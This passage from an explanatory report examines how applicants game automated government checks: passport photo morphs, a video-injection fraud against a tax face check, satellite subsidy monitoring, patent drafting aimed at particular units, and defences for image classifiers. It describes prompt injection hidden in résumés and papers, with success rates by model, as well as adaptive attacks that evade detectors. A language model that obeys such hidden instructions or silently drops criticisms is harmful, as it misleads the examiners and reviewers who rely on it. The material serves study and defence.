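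False alarms may be the larger practical problem. Suppose an office receives a million photographs, of which 100 are morphs, and already has a trusted picture of every person. With the figures above, the detector would flag 72 morphs and about 10,000 genuine photographs, so only about one in 140 flagged photographs would be a morph. An official who investigated them all would soon get used to finding nothing and might approve a real morph.

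Mei Ngan of NIST suggests that agencies could first run morph detectors in the background and investigate flagged cases afterwards, Biometric Update reports. Agencies would learn how well the detectors work on their own photographs without delaying anyone's passport. A morph could still get into a passport during the trial, but the agency could cancel that passport later.

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025) gives guidance for organisations that want to use morph detection. It covers how to use the software and how to investigate a suspicious photograph (CADE, *NIST issues guidelines to detect fake face photos and prevent identity fraud*). The best procedure combines automated tools, human review and a set process for suspected morphs, according to a summary in Fordham's *NIST releases article to combat face morph detection*.

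Researchers are also trying to reverse the blending. NIST's *FATE MORPH* now includes tests of "demorphing" software, which is designed to recover the original faces from a morph. If it worked reliably, an investigator could get a picture of the second person, not just a warning that the photograph may be a morph. An imperfect result could still be a useful lead, as long as nobody treats the reconstructed face as proof of identity.

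#### Taking the photograph at the office

The most direct defence is to stop accepting photographs from applicants. If an official takes the picture at the passport office, the applicant has no file to alter. Germany stopped accepting printed passport photographs in May 2025. Applicants now have the picture taken at the office or by a photographer who sends it to the authorities over a secure connection.

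Taking photographs at the passport office costs money and is inconvenient for people who live far away. Allowing outside photographers reduces the inconvenience, but a dishonest photographer could then submit a morph. Taking photographs at the office also does nothing about morphs in passports already issued, which can remain valid for ten years.

Comparing a new photograph with an earlier one lets people keep applying from home, but it requires an earlier photograph that the office can trust. First-time applicants have none, and children's faces change quickly. If the photograph in the old passport was a morph of two people, either of them could apply to renew it and pass the comparison.

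Image generators have made morphs easier to produce, mainly because they can repair the double edges and uneven skin that once required careful retouching. However, anyone with a graphics program could already use the basic technique. Taking applicants' photographs in person stops generated morphs as effectively as handmade ones.

### Prepared videos in a Chinese tax authority's face check

Live capture is much weaker when applicants use their own phones. In 2021 Chinese state media reported that prosecutors in Shanghai had charged two people with deceiving a face check that the tax authorities used to verify identity. The pair had reportedly bought other people's personal details and high-resolution portraits. They used an app to turn the portraits into videos in which the faces nodded, blinked and opened their mouths, as the check required.

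They then used a modified phone that fed the prepared video to the system instead of the camera's picture, which security specialists call an injection attack. Passing the check under other people's identities let the pair set up a shell company and issue false tax invoices, reportedly worth about 500 million yuan ($76 million). That figure is the face value of the invoices, not the tax lost.

The face matcher worked as designed, because the videos did show the people whose identities the pair were using. The fraud defeated the test of whether a live person was in front of the camera. It was ordinary fakery, with no sign of a computed perturbation. A morph detector would not have helped, since each video showed only one person's face.

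An agency could ask for movements that are hard to prepare in advance, such as turning the head in a random direction. In 2021, a fraudster would have needed to make several videos to pass this test. By 2026, software could animate a face in real time, so random instructions gave much less protection. The agency also needs evidence that the video came from the phone's camera, such as a check that nobody has tampered with the phone or the app. Even that check would not catch someone who held a screen up to an untampered camera.

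The Shanghai case required more preparation than the masks and held-up pictures that people tried on ID.me, but once the pair had a modified phone, they could reuse it with each new stolen portrait. This makes injection attractive for organised fraud, where the same preparation can serve many false applications.

### Satellite checks of farm subsidies

Farmers in the EU who apply for area-based payments declare which parcels of land they farm and how they use them. Since 2023, member states have had to run an Area Monitoring System, which checks these declarations against satellite images throughout the season. Most of the images come from the EU's Sentinel satellites. A classifier uses changes in a parcel over time to estimate, for instance, whether the farmer grew maize or mowed a meadow. If the result contradicts the declaration or is inconclusive, the agency can ask the farmer for more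 evidence, including a geotagged photograph, which records where the farmer took it.

When a subsidy application is checked against satellite images, the farmer does not supply the image and can change only what is on the ground, unlike a trademark applicant, who can change every pixel in a file by two steps, or a passport applicant. The change must also affect the image on the right dates, since the system compares many images and clouds hide some of them.

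Sentinel-2's resolution makes this difficult. In its sharpest colour bands, one pixel covers 10 by 10 metres. A coloured sheet of 2 by 2 metres laid in a field would cover 4% of a pixel, so it could change that pixel's value by only about 4% of the difference in brightness between the sheet and the crop. To make even this small change across a hectare, or 100 pixels, a farmer would need 100 sheets. Sheets large enough to have a strong effect would be conspicuous and might damage the crop.

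Small parcels are easier to misclassify, even when everyone is honest. A square parcel of 0.25 hectares is 50 metres wide and covers about 25 pixels. If it lines up with the pixel grid, 16 of those pixels lie along the edge, where hedges, roads and the neighbour's crop can affect the reading. A system's error rate therefore depends on parcel size as well as on the crop and the weather, and the rate in a region of large wheat fields is a poor guide to the rate in a region of small mountain meadows.

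If the system wrongly accepts a declaration, the agency may pay for land that does not qualify, whereas a wrong rejection means the farmer has to provide more evidence. Someone who wants to cheat needs a wrong acceptance, so an overall accuracy figure can hide the error rate that matters for manipulation, which is the rate of wrong acceptances.

#### Attacks in the laboratory

Researchers have shown that classifiers of satellite and aerial images, like other image classifiers, are vulnerable to computed perturbations. In most experiments, they altered the image file after the satellite or aircraft had taken the picture. A farmer could do the same only by breaking into the agency's systems or those of its image supplier, which would be a much more serious crime than filing a false declaration.

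Some researchers have also tried physical attacks, printing computed patterns and putting them on or around cars to stop software from detecting the cars in pictures taken from above. These experiments are closer to what an applicant could do, but they used pictures in which a car covered many pixels. In a Sentinel-2 image, a car is smaller than one pixel, so the details of such a pattern would disappear. The experiments also targeted single pictures, while the subsidy system follows a field over months.

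#### Geotagged photographs

The farmer does control the geotagged photograph, which is the weaker part of the system. A farmer who has not mown a meadow could photograph a neighbour's, use software to give the phone a false location, or photograph a picture on a screen. An agency's app can require the farmer to take the picture within it, and can record the time and the camera's position and direction. This stops someone from uploading an old file, but the farmer still controls the phone, as the Shanghai pair controlled theirs.

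Image generators make it easy to produce a believable picture of a mown meadow, with the right hills in the background if the farmer supplies a real photograph to start from. They do not change the satellite record, so if the meadow still looks unmown in satellite images from the following weeks, the agency has a reason to distrust the photograph. But agencies are likely to ask for a photograph when cloud or a small parcel made the satellite result inconclusive, and the comparison is less useful in those cases.

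Most known subsidy fraud has not needed doctored images. In Greece, European prosecutors have investigated people suspected of claiming money for pasture they neither owned nor leased. Satellite images can show that land is pasture but not who has the right to claim subsidies for it, so even a perfect classifier would accept these claims.

### Why nobody has confirmed a perturbation attack

The lack of confirmed attacks is limited evidence that none have occurred, because an attack would be hard to notice and to prove. Examining attorneys look for floating logos and reused photographs, and a small perturbation causes neither. If the classifier mislabeled the picture, an official would probably assume it was an ordinary error. To confirm an attack, an investigator would need to show that the classifier labels the unaltered picture differently and that the applicant altered it on purpose. But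 an agency usually has only the version the applicant filed.

A better reason to think that such attacks have been rare so far is that applicants have had little need for them. More than a third of the trademark applications that Beebe and Fromer judged fraudulent ended in registration, some with pictures that anyone could have found through Google. People also did most of the checks on those photographs, and a perturbation does not fool a person. This could change if agencies let classifiers clear photographs without human review, because a forger would then have a reason to target the software.

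## Steering by wording and by hidden instructions

Patent classifiers work mainly on text, which applicants can change more easily than pixels. Patent attorneys openly choose words that steer an application toward a particular unit. An applicant can also hide text in a file that software reads but officials don't see. Both practices are far better documented than computed changes to images.

### Targeted drafting

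Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent application on 14 February 1876 under the title "Improvement in Telegraphy". The US government later alleged in court that he had deliberately kept the title vague and not mentioned transmitting speech. According to the government, the examiner did not realise that the application covered speech, so he never searched for earlier work on it. The office granted the patent three weeks after filing, and the patent survived the litigation.

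Crouch's *An Old Trick in the Patent Book* compares Bell's wording with what attorneys now call targeted drafting, wording an application so that the patent office routes it to a more favourable art unit. Bell's title allegedly misdirected the search, whereas modern drafters mostly want a different examiner.

Many patent applicants want to avoid the patent office units that handle business methods. In 2014 the US Supreme Court made it harder to patent abstract ideas in *Alice v. CLS Bank*, and the share of applications allowed in those units fell sharply. IPWatchdog's *Changes in Patent Language to Ensure Eligibility Under Alice* reports that drafters responded by stressing the technical side of an invention in the title, the abstract and the first claim, and that substantially fewer new filings ended up in the business-method class. Some of that drop probably came from companies filing fewer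 such applications.

The claims also got longer. The first independent claim averaged 247 words in patents issued in 2014, then grew by about 8.5% between 2015 and 2016 and by 16% between 2016 and 2017. A longer claim usually protects less, because a competitor infringes only by copying every element in it. The article therefore considers part of the change an improvement, but warns that drafters could also add technical words that hide what an invention is for.

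Steering by wording does not always work. In a comment on the article, Mark Nowotarski wrote that the chief patent counsel of a major credit card company was confident that the company's outside lawyers knew how to keep its applications out of the business-method units. When Nowotarski checked, the patent office was still classifying the company's applications as business methods.

In a webinar for patent attorneys, *How Classification Works at the USPTO and the Implications on Prosecution Outcomes*, Quinn, McLoughlin and colleagues (2020) reworded an example claim to a neural network that sorts customers' product reviews. As first written, the claim belonged in a business-method class, whose art unit allowed 8.7% of applications. After they added nodes that mimic the human brain and a mechanism for training the network, the claim belonged in the artificial intelligence class, whose art unit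 allowed 80.4%, although the network still sorted product reviews.

Almost any neural network has nodes and a way to train them, so the applicant gives up very little by adding these words. But the 72-point gap overstates the benefit, since the two units receive different applications. The presenters also had a reason to choose a dramatic example, because they were advertising a service that predicts classifications.

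The example used the old classification scheme, in which a single code decided the route. When the office switched to CPC symbols, Young and Michaelis (2021), in *6 Ways To Guide Applications Under New Patent Classification*, told attorneys they would have more opportunity to steer applications. They advised looking up which units handle an invention's key terms, checking how often those units allow applications, and changing the terms if the allowance rates are low. For example, an attorney could present a software invention as an improvement to a device, such as better position detection. Young and Michaelis may have been too optimistic, because the new routing software also weighs examiners' caseloads, which wording cannot influence.

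### Selling predictions of the art unit

Attorneys can buy a LexisNexis tool to help with targeted drafting, which predicts the art unit from keywords in a draft. According to a company product note, its predictions are more accurate for a group of related units than for a single unit. That may be enough for an applicant who only wants to avoid business methods, but not for one who wants a particular lenient unit in a related area.

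LexisNexis offered more tailored advice with Serco, a contractor that classified applications for the patent office. Serco won its classification contract in 2006 and had processed two million applications by March 2013, according to Serco (2013). For the companies' "Pre-Filing Classification Reports", people with experience assigning art units reviewed a draft and suggested "subtle patent drafting changes" to target other units. Two of the four presenters at the 2020 webinar came from Serco.

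A contractor has a conflict of interest if it classifies applications and also advises applicants on how to get a different classification. Under federal procurement rules, contracting officers must identify such conflicts early and avoid, neutralise or mitigate the significant ones. Engstrom and colleagues were unsure how well the patent office did this.

The USPTO did restrict what Serco could do with the applications. Its *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Serco Patent Processing System (PPS)* (2021) says that the team processing them shares no information from them with other parts of Serco or with commercial partners, and that classifiers can see only the work assigned to them. This protects inventors' secrets, but someone who has learned which words lead to which code can still sell advice to clients without revealing anything from a confidential file.

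### Who gains from gaming

Engstrom and colleagues illustrate their concern about well-funded applicants with a tool the US Securities and Exchange Commission uses to pick investment advisers for closer scrutiny. A large firm can employ computer scientists to work out what the tool flags and write its disclosures accordingly. Because a small firm can't do this, it may face more of the enforcement even if it behaves no worse. Engstrom and colleagues also expect people to stop supporting the government's use of AI if they think the system is rigged.

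The same report acknowledges that gaming can sometimes be harmless or even beneficial. Governments may tolerate some of it to soften a rigid rule, and some scholars defend lax taxation of the cash economy, arguing that it helps poorer people. Crouch compares targeted drafting to looking for a willing counterpart in a negotiation. An attorney could add that if two units treat the same invention differently, choosing the lenient one only protects the client from bad luck.

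That defence has some force, because applicants did not create the differences between examiners. But it doesn't help inventors who cannot pay for a prediction and must take whichever examiner the office assigns. Making the units more consistent would help both groups. Language models have probably made it easy for anyone to reword a claim, so the remaining advantage may lie mostly in data about units and examiners.

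### A model of applicants who respond to the classifier

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this situation as a game with two moves. The agency publishes a classifier f, which gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. An applicant with true features x then submits whatever x′ maximises the gain minus the cost, as in Podimata's expression, which here is f(x′) − c(x, x′). The agency wants f(x′) to match the correct label for the original x, so it has to choose f with the applicant's response in mind. Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so an applicant changes their features to gain acceptance only if the change costs less than 2.

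Suppose a patent office scores how technical each application is, from 0 to 10. Inventions that truly score 5 or more belong in the computing unit, and the rest belong in the business-method unit. Getting into the computing unit is worth 2 to every applicant, and rewording an application costs 1 for each point gained. Applicants will therefore reword if they are less than two points short of 5.

| True score | Result with the threshold at 5 | Result with the threshold at 7 |
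|---|---|---|
| 2 | Business methods | Business methods |
| 4 | Rewords to 5, gets computing | Business methods |
| 6 | Computing | Rewords to 7, gets computing |
| 8 | Computing | Computing |

With the threshold at 5, the office sends the invention that scores 4 to the wrong unit. With the threshold at 7, it sorts all four correctly, but the applicant with a true score of 6 has to pay for rewording to get the right result. If that applicant is too honest to exaggerate, or doesn't know that others do, the office sends the invention to the wrong unit.

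The higher threshold also works only if everyone faces the same cost per point. An applicant who pays half that cost can gain almost four points, so an invention that scores 4 passes the threshold of 7. An applicant who pays twice that cost can gain less than one point, so an invention that scores 5.5 is classified with business methods. No single threshold is right for both, which supports the concern about well-funded applicants.

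Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to build a nearly optimal classifier when costs have a simple structure, as in the example, where the cost depends on how far the score rises. For costs in general, even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to the more modest goal of finding a classifier that no small adjustment would improve. No fast method can do this in general unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false.

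These are worst-case results, and an agency may not need the best possible classifier. Hardt and colleagues also tested their approach, which models how spammers would respond, on review spam from a Brazilian social network. Their classifier beat a standard one even when the spammers gamed only a little and its assumptions about how hard gaming is were partly wrong.

They do not think an agency can solve the problem by keeping its classifier secret, because information leaks and outsiders can learn from past decisions. Sales of art-unit predictions support that view. In their model, however, the correct label stays the same whatever the applicant changes. If a drafter adds real technical detail to avoid a business-method unit, the application may improve, but in the model that change would be only a cost.

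### Repeated adaptation in trademark applications

The game above ends after one round, but an agency and its applicants keep responding to each other. Katyal and Kesari (2020), in *Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence, and the Role of the Private Sector*, describe how this could work for trademarks. Companies train search tools on the trademark office's past decisions, and applicants use the tools to choose names that are likely to succeed. This changes the mix of applications, so the office adjusts its own software and procedures. The companies then retrain their tools on the new decisions, and the cycle repeats.

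Katyal and Kesari think this could improve trademarks, because applicants would drop names with obvious conflicts and leave the office with fewer easy cases. That seems right for an applicant who wants a distinctive name. But an applicant who wants to imitate a famous brand could use the same tools to find a similar name that the office's search would miss.

They presented the cycle as a theoretical model and did not observe it. They did compare search tools, using marks collected in 2019 and searched for between 2019 and 2020. For each mark, they counted how many of the earlier marks that could block its registration each tool found. The office's public search at the time found 14.6%, while four commercial tools found 10.6%, 37.0%, 61.0% and 69.1%. Applicants who paid for one of the better tools could therefore learn much more about likely conflicts than those who used the free one.

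Markify funded the study and makes the tool that found 61.0%, though Katyal and Kesari say the company had no influence on the work. The figures are also too old to show how the tools compare now, because the office has since replaced its public search system and added image search.

### Hidden instructions for language models

Targeted drafting changes words that an examiner can read. A newer technique, prompt injection, places text in a document so that a language model follows it as an instruction. It works because the model receives the user's request and the document as one stream of text. Developers train models to treat the document only as material to work on, but this training sometimes fails. In March 2023, for example, hidden text on a personal webpage made Microsoft's Bing chatbot give false information.

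This matters more to agencies as their staff start using language models. On 1 July 2026 the US trademark office (USPTO) gave all its work units, including examining attorneys, access to an internal tool called Scout LLM. The USPTO says the tool summarises information, analyses data, researches topics and drafts text. It can also search the web. If an examining attorney asks it to summarise a long attachment, or to check whether an applicant sells shirts, it may read a file or website that the applicant wrote.

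The attorney still makes the decision, and there is no known case of an applicant manipulating Scout. But a summary that leaves out important evidence can mislead an attorney, just as a wrong search code can. The best evidence on how people use hidden text comes from job applications and research papers.

#### Hidden text in résumés

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment software company hireEZ. Their detector flagged hidden text meant to influence screening in 2,030 of them, or about 1%. They call this a lower bound because the detector may have missed some. But in samples they checked by hand, only about 86% of the flags were correct, which would lower the share of correctly flagged résumés to roughly 0.9%.

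More than 90% of the flagged résumés hid only data, such as extra skills or invented experience, rather than instructions for a model. This trick is older than language models and also works on simple keyword searches, which is why it already appeared in résumés from 2019. In the dataset that goes back to that year, the share of résumés with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in late 2025.

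Hidden keywords are probably a greater risk than hidden instructions for patent and trademark classifiers too, since most classifiers do not follow instructions. A patent applicant could hide terms from another field to influence which classification symbol the application receives. But the terms would stay in the file, where an investigator could find them, and they would be much harder to explain than an unusual choice of visible words.

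#### Hidden instructions in research papers

In July 2025, Lin found 18 arXiv preprints with instructions for language models hidden in white or microscopic text (*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, 2025). Ten contained a demand for a positive review, three contained an instruction to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three contained a detailed outline of the review, including the minor weaknesses the model should mention.

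Lin found no hidden instructions on four other preprint servers, but authors could have included them in the version they sent to reviewers and removed them before publishing. *PhantomLint* (2025) also reports hidden instructions in CVs, student theses and a book chapter. One thesis contained an instruction for the model to replace every word with "cheater", apparently to sabotage summaries.

Some people defended the hidden instructions as traps for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this explanation because an author setting a real trap would ask for something that does not help them, such as a review of a different paper. Almost identical wording in several papers suggests that authors copied the idea from one another, perhaps without much thought.

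#### Whether the instructions work

Early tests gave mixed results, partly because language models already gave favorable reviews without hidden instructions. In *Publish to Perish* (2025), a model did not follow a hidden request to leave out negative points, and its review was positive with or without the hidden text. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found that simple instructions raised acceptance rates to as high as 100%, but many models accepted more than 95% of papers without them.

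*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by looking only at papers that a model had first scored below 8 out of 10. The study tested 12 language models on 898 papers from the AI conferences NeurIPS and ICLR. People reading an altered paper saw an ordinary notice, but software that extracted the text received an instruction to write only a positive review. The table shows how many of the low-scoring papers then reached at least 8.

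| Model | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 94.1% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.4% | 69.4% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.2% | 47.4% | 25.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 4.9% | 0.4% |

The results depend heavily on the choice of model, so an agency that switches models after testing would have to test again. The wording and position of the hidden instruction also changed the results considerably, so a model that resists one instruction may still follow another.

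Scores may also not reflect the full effect. GPT-5.4 listed fewer criticisms for about a third of the altered papers, though its scores barely changed. Some of that may be ordinary variation between reviews, but one objection missing from a summary could matter to an examining attorney even if the overall assessment stayed the same.

When Lin explicitly asked a model for criticism, hidden instructions did not change its answer. The test was informal, but it suggests that asking a model to identify specific problems, such as possible conflicts with earlier marks, may be safer than asking for a general opinion.

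Language models that act as agents, using tools to carry out longer tasks, face the same problem. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models in 41,824 attack runs that hid instructions in the material the models worked with. A substantial share of the attacks succeeded, and more capable models were not necessarily more resistant. The models rarely refused openly, so an official would often get no warning that a document contained an instruction.

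#### Detecting hidden text

General detectors, which look for suspicious wording, do poorly on long documents. *SafeReview* (2026) tested one, Prompt Guard 2, on research papers. The detector missed 88.1% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 10.6% of the clean papers. A stricter alarm threshold cut false alarms to 5.4% but raised the share of missed attacks to 93.8%.

Zhang and colleagues found similar problems when they tested three detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which had hidden text.

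| Detector | Share of hidden text caught | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 5% | 45.5% |
| PromptArmor | 7% | 58.3% |
| DataSentinel | 87% | 0.9% |

DataSentinel caught most of the hidden text only because it flagged nearly every résumé. The other two detectors mainly look for instructions, so they missed the hidden keywords. A list of skills is normal in a résumé and is suspicious only because it is hidden.

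A better approach is to compare what a person sees on the page with the text that software extracts. Zhang and colleagues built two detectors that do this. The first checks for signs such as tiny letters or text in the background colour, then passes anything suspicious to a language model. It took 1.35 seconds and cost about $0.0001 per résumé. The second gives a vision-language model both the page images and the extracted text. When it flagged a résumé, it was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 86.1% for the first, but it took about 25 seconds and cost $0.0134 per résumé.

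At those prices, checking the 630,000 patent applications the USPTO expects in a year would cost about $63 with the first detector and $8,400 with the second. The real cost would be higher because patent applications are longer than résumés. Length could be a bigger obstacle than cost, since the second detector often timed out on documents longer than 20 pages.

It is less clear how much hidden text these detectors miss. The researchers checked 100 of the 61,151 résumés that both detectors had passed and found no hidden text. But that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, or roughly 1,800 résumés, which is more than twice the 878 that at least one detector flagged.

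#### Preventing hidden text from having an effect

An agency can also tell its model to ignore any instructions in a document. In *INFUSE*, this was the most effective single defence, although its effect on the models' performance on their normal work varied. It is easy to try, but it does not protect against hidden keywords, because they are not instructions.

Another option is to turn each page into an image and have the software read only what is visible. This should remove most hidden text, whether instructions or keywords, because the model never receives it. It would take more computing, and errors in reading the image could change a chemical formula or a number in a claim. The software might also still read very small or faint print that a person would miss.

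Organisers of the machine learning conference ICML used hidden instructions in 2026 to catch reviewers who broke its rules on using language models. They rejected the submissions of 398 such reviewers, according to *IntraGuard* (2026). The traps could work only if the reviewers' chatbots followed the hidden text, so this is evidence that hidden instructions still worked on tools in use that year. An agency could plant harmless instructions in test documents to find out whether its own tools follow them.

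None of these defences stops an applicant from putting the same keywords in the visible text. That is targeted drafting again, but an examiner can read the words and dispute the classification.

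## Technical defences and how well they hold

Developers usually report a defended classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs and its robust accuracy, the share of inputs it still classifies correctly when someone attacks each one within a stated limit. Robust accuracy depends on how good the attack was. Many published figures fell sharply once researchers tried an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence.

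### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers attack the training images and teach the model to give the correct labels anyway. They look for the parameters θ that solve this problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

The inner part is the attacker's usual problem, applied to each training image x with label y. The outer part is ordinary training, which adjusts θ to lower the average loss E[…], but with the loss computed on attacked images. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly, so developers approximate it with a few steps of PGD. With ten steps, each image needs ten backward passes for the attack and one for training, so training takes about eleven times as much computing as ordinary training.

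*RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 of these models with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model on each benchmark.

| Benchmark and limit | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same model | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories), 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
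| CIFAR-100 (100 categories), 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories), 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these figures may understate what is possible now. They are still a large improvement on 2017, when a network trained by Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% on CIFAR-10 in an easier test.

Part of the gap between the last two columns exists because the best ordinary models have better designs. Bunzel compared hardened models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found an average loss of ordinary accuracy of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per category, against 5,000 in CIFAR-10, which probably explains much of the difference. Hardening could therefore also cause a large loss of accuracy at a trademark office with more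 than 4,000 design codes, some of them very rare.

An agency can estimate when the trade is worth it. Suppose it has to choose between the two ImageNet models in the table, and the ordinary one is always wrong when attacked. If p is the share of applications that applicants attack, the models make equally many errors when

91.0 × (1 − p) = 78.8 × (1 − p) + 62.1 × p

The break-even point is p ≈ 0.16, so the hardened model makes more errors in total unless applicants manipulate about one application in six. If an error caused by manipulation does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even point falls to about 2%. Nobody has confirmed such an attack on an agency, so hardening that adds this many errors on ordinary applications is difficult to justify today.

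Adversarial training has held up better under adaptive attacks than most defences, but mainly against the kind of change the developers trained for. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that the protection does not carry over to other kinds. If a classifier has been trained to resist faint noise, an applicant can try a patch or a rotation instead. Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, describes testing 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. When each model faced its most damaging attack, accuracy was below that of random guessing.

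### Cleaning the input

An office can try to remove a perturbation by compressing an image, blurring it or reducing its range of colours before passing it to the classifier. It can do this even if it bought the classifier from someone else. Jia and colleagues found that these steps weaken attacks but rarely stop them.

Cleaning also removes detail that the classifier needs. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that one network was 45.0% accurate on unattacked images with JPEG compression at quality 50, compared with 84.7% with the paper's own filtering method. The loss from compression seems unusually large, and a classifier trained on compressed images would probably lose much less. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the same network scored 14.3% with JPEG compression at quality 75 and 74.3% with the paper's method. The attackers knew everything about the classifier but did not know it had a defence, so 74.3%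 is an upper limit.

Some cleaning methods look strong only because they hide the gradient, a problem researchers call gradient masking. Suppose the office reduces an image from 256 brightness levels to 16. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded level the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But the classifier is as weak as before. The attacker can calculate the gradient as if the rounding did not exist, make the change large enough to change the rounded level, and check the result with the rounding switched on.

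Diffusion purification, a more ambitious form of cleaning, adds random noise to the image to drown out the perturbation, then uses an image generator to remove the noise and rebuild the picture. One such method, DiffPure, scored 67.0% in the *DRIFT* test. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues later found two faults in how researchers had tested this defence. Earlier attackers had calculated the gradient through the generator incorrectly, and they had tried the random cleaning only once per image. With both faults corrected, the robustness collapsed, even when the defence cleaned the image several times and took a majority vote. A second team confirmed the result.

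A generator can also alter details of an unusual logo while removing noise, so a trademark office that used one would need to send the cleaned picture only to the classifier.

### Detecting altered inputs

A detector flags images that look attacked but does not alter them. This appeals to agencies because a person can then review the file, and the classifier does not have to change. But an attacker who knows about the detector can compute a change to the image that fools both the detector and the classifier. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten published detectors they tested this way.

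*Backdoor as Probe* (2026) includes an adaptive attack on its own defence for CLIP, which makes it a good example of how such an attack works. The defence computes a response p for each image and treats a response above a threshold τ as a sign of an attack. The attacker therefore looks for the change that maximises

L(f(x + δ), y) − β · max(0, p(x + δ) − τ)

The first term of the attacker's objective rewards a wrong label. The second penalises any detector response above the alarm threshold, and β sets the weight of that penalty. With β at 0, the attacker ignores the detector, and robust accuracy on ImageNet was 39.6%. It fell to 27.2% with β at 0.1, but rose to 34.7% with β at 1 because keeping the detector's response low weakened the attack too much.

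The defence still helped, since undefended CLIP scored 0.3% against the attack with β at 0.1. Even with the defence, almost three quarters of the attacks worked. A detector with that record could catch careless applicants, but an agency that treated unflagged images as genuine would make a serious mistake. Because attacks are rare, the detector would also raise many false alarms for each attack it caught, the same problem that makes morph detectors hard to use.

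### Several models and random choices

An agency could run several classifiers and take a majority vote. Suppose an altered logo has a 40% chance of fooling each of three models, and the chances are independent. At least two of them will be wrong with probability

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ ≈ 0.35

If an attacker has a 40% chance of fooling each of three models, and the models fail independently, a majority vote lowers the attacker's chance of success only to 35%. If the chance per model is 10%, the vote lowers it to about 3%, so voting works well only for models that are already hard to fool. Real models also tend to fail together, which makes voting less effective. Attackers who design a change to fool several substitute models at once are already doing what they need to do to beat a vote.

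Mixing different kinds of model is more promising. Bunzel found that MixedNUTS, which combines a hardened classifier with an ordinary one, lost the least accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images of any hardened entry, coming within 4.3 points of the best ordinary model. Sen and colleagues describe ensemble adversarial training, which uses other models only during training. Tramèr and colleagues added perturbations computed on those models to the training images, and the resulting ImageNet classifiers resisted black-box attacks, the kind an applicant is most likely to use.

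Randomisation makes the classifier's behaviour unpredictable, for example by resizing each image by a random amount. An attacker can still average the gradient over many random sizes and keep the changes that work on most of them. Nasery and colleagues used a similar method to make their changes survive compression and blur.

Random choices are more effective against attackers who learn by querying the tool, because they add noise to the differences between its answers. Sen and colleagues cite a benchmark by Dong and colleagues that found this. Randomness also makes the results less consistent. If two firms file nearly identical logos on the same day, a randomised tool may code one as a large cat and the other as a dog, and the office would have to explain the difference. Recording the random choices would at least let the office reproduce each result.

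Other add-ons steer attackers the wrong way by distorting the scores that a system returns. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) shows how to beat one of these, called AAA-sine. The attacker tries to lower a score as usual and, after several attempts without progress, tries to raise it instead. Alternating this way reduced accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%. Such add-ons work with bought-in models, but they do little for an office that publishes only labels.

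### Certified robustness

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to an application below a certain size can alter its label. Unlike testing, the proof also covers attacks within that limit that nobody has invented yet.

#### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can turn almost any classifier into a certified one. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. A small change to the original shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a few of the labels.

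The noise has a standard deviation of σ per pixel. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the winner stays the same for every change whose L2 length is less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. The researchers derived the radius by considering the classifier that would be easiest to fool with these vote shares, which has a straight boundary at right angles to the change in the input. If that classifier keeps its label, so does every other classifier with the same vote shares. They also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

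Suppose a classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies of a puma logo as a large cat and 10% as a mountain, with σ at 0.25:

R = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32

Now an applicant changes each of the logo's 10,000 pixels by 2/255. The length of that change is

√10,000 × 2/255 ≈ 0.78

This is more than twice the radius, so the guarantee does not cover it. Even a change of 1/255 in every pixel, the smallest the file can record, has a length of 0.39, which is also outside the radius. The guarantee would cover a change of 2/255 in at most about 1,670 pixels.

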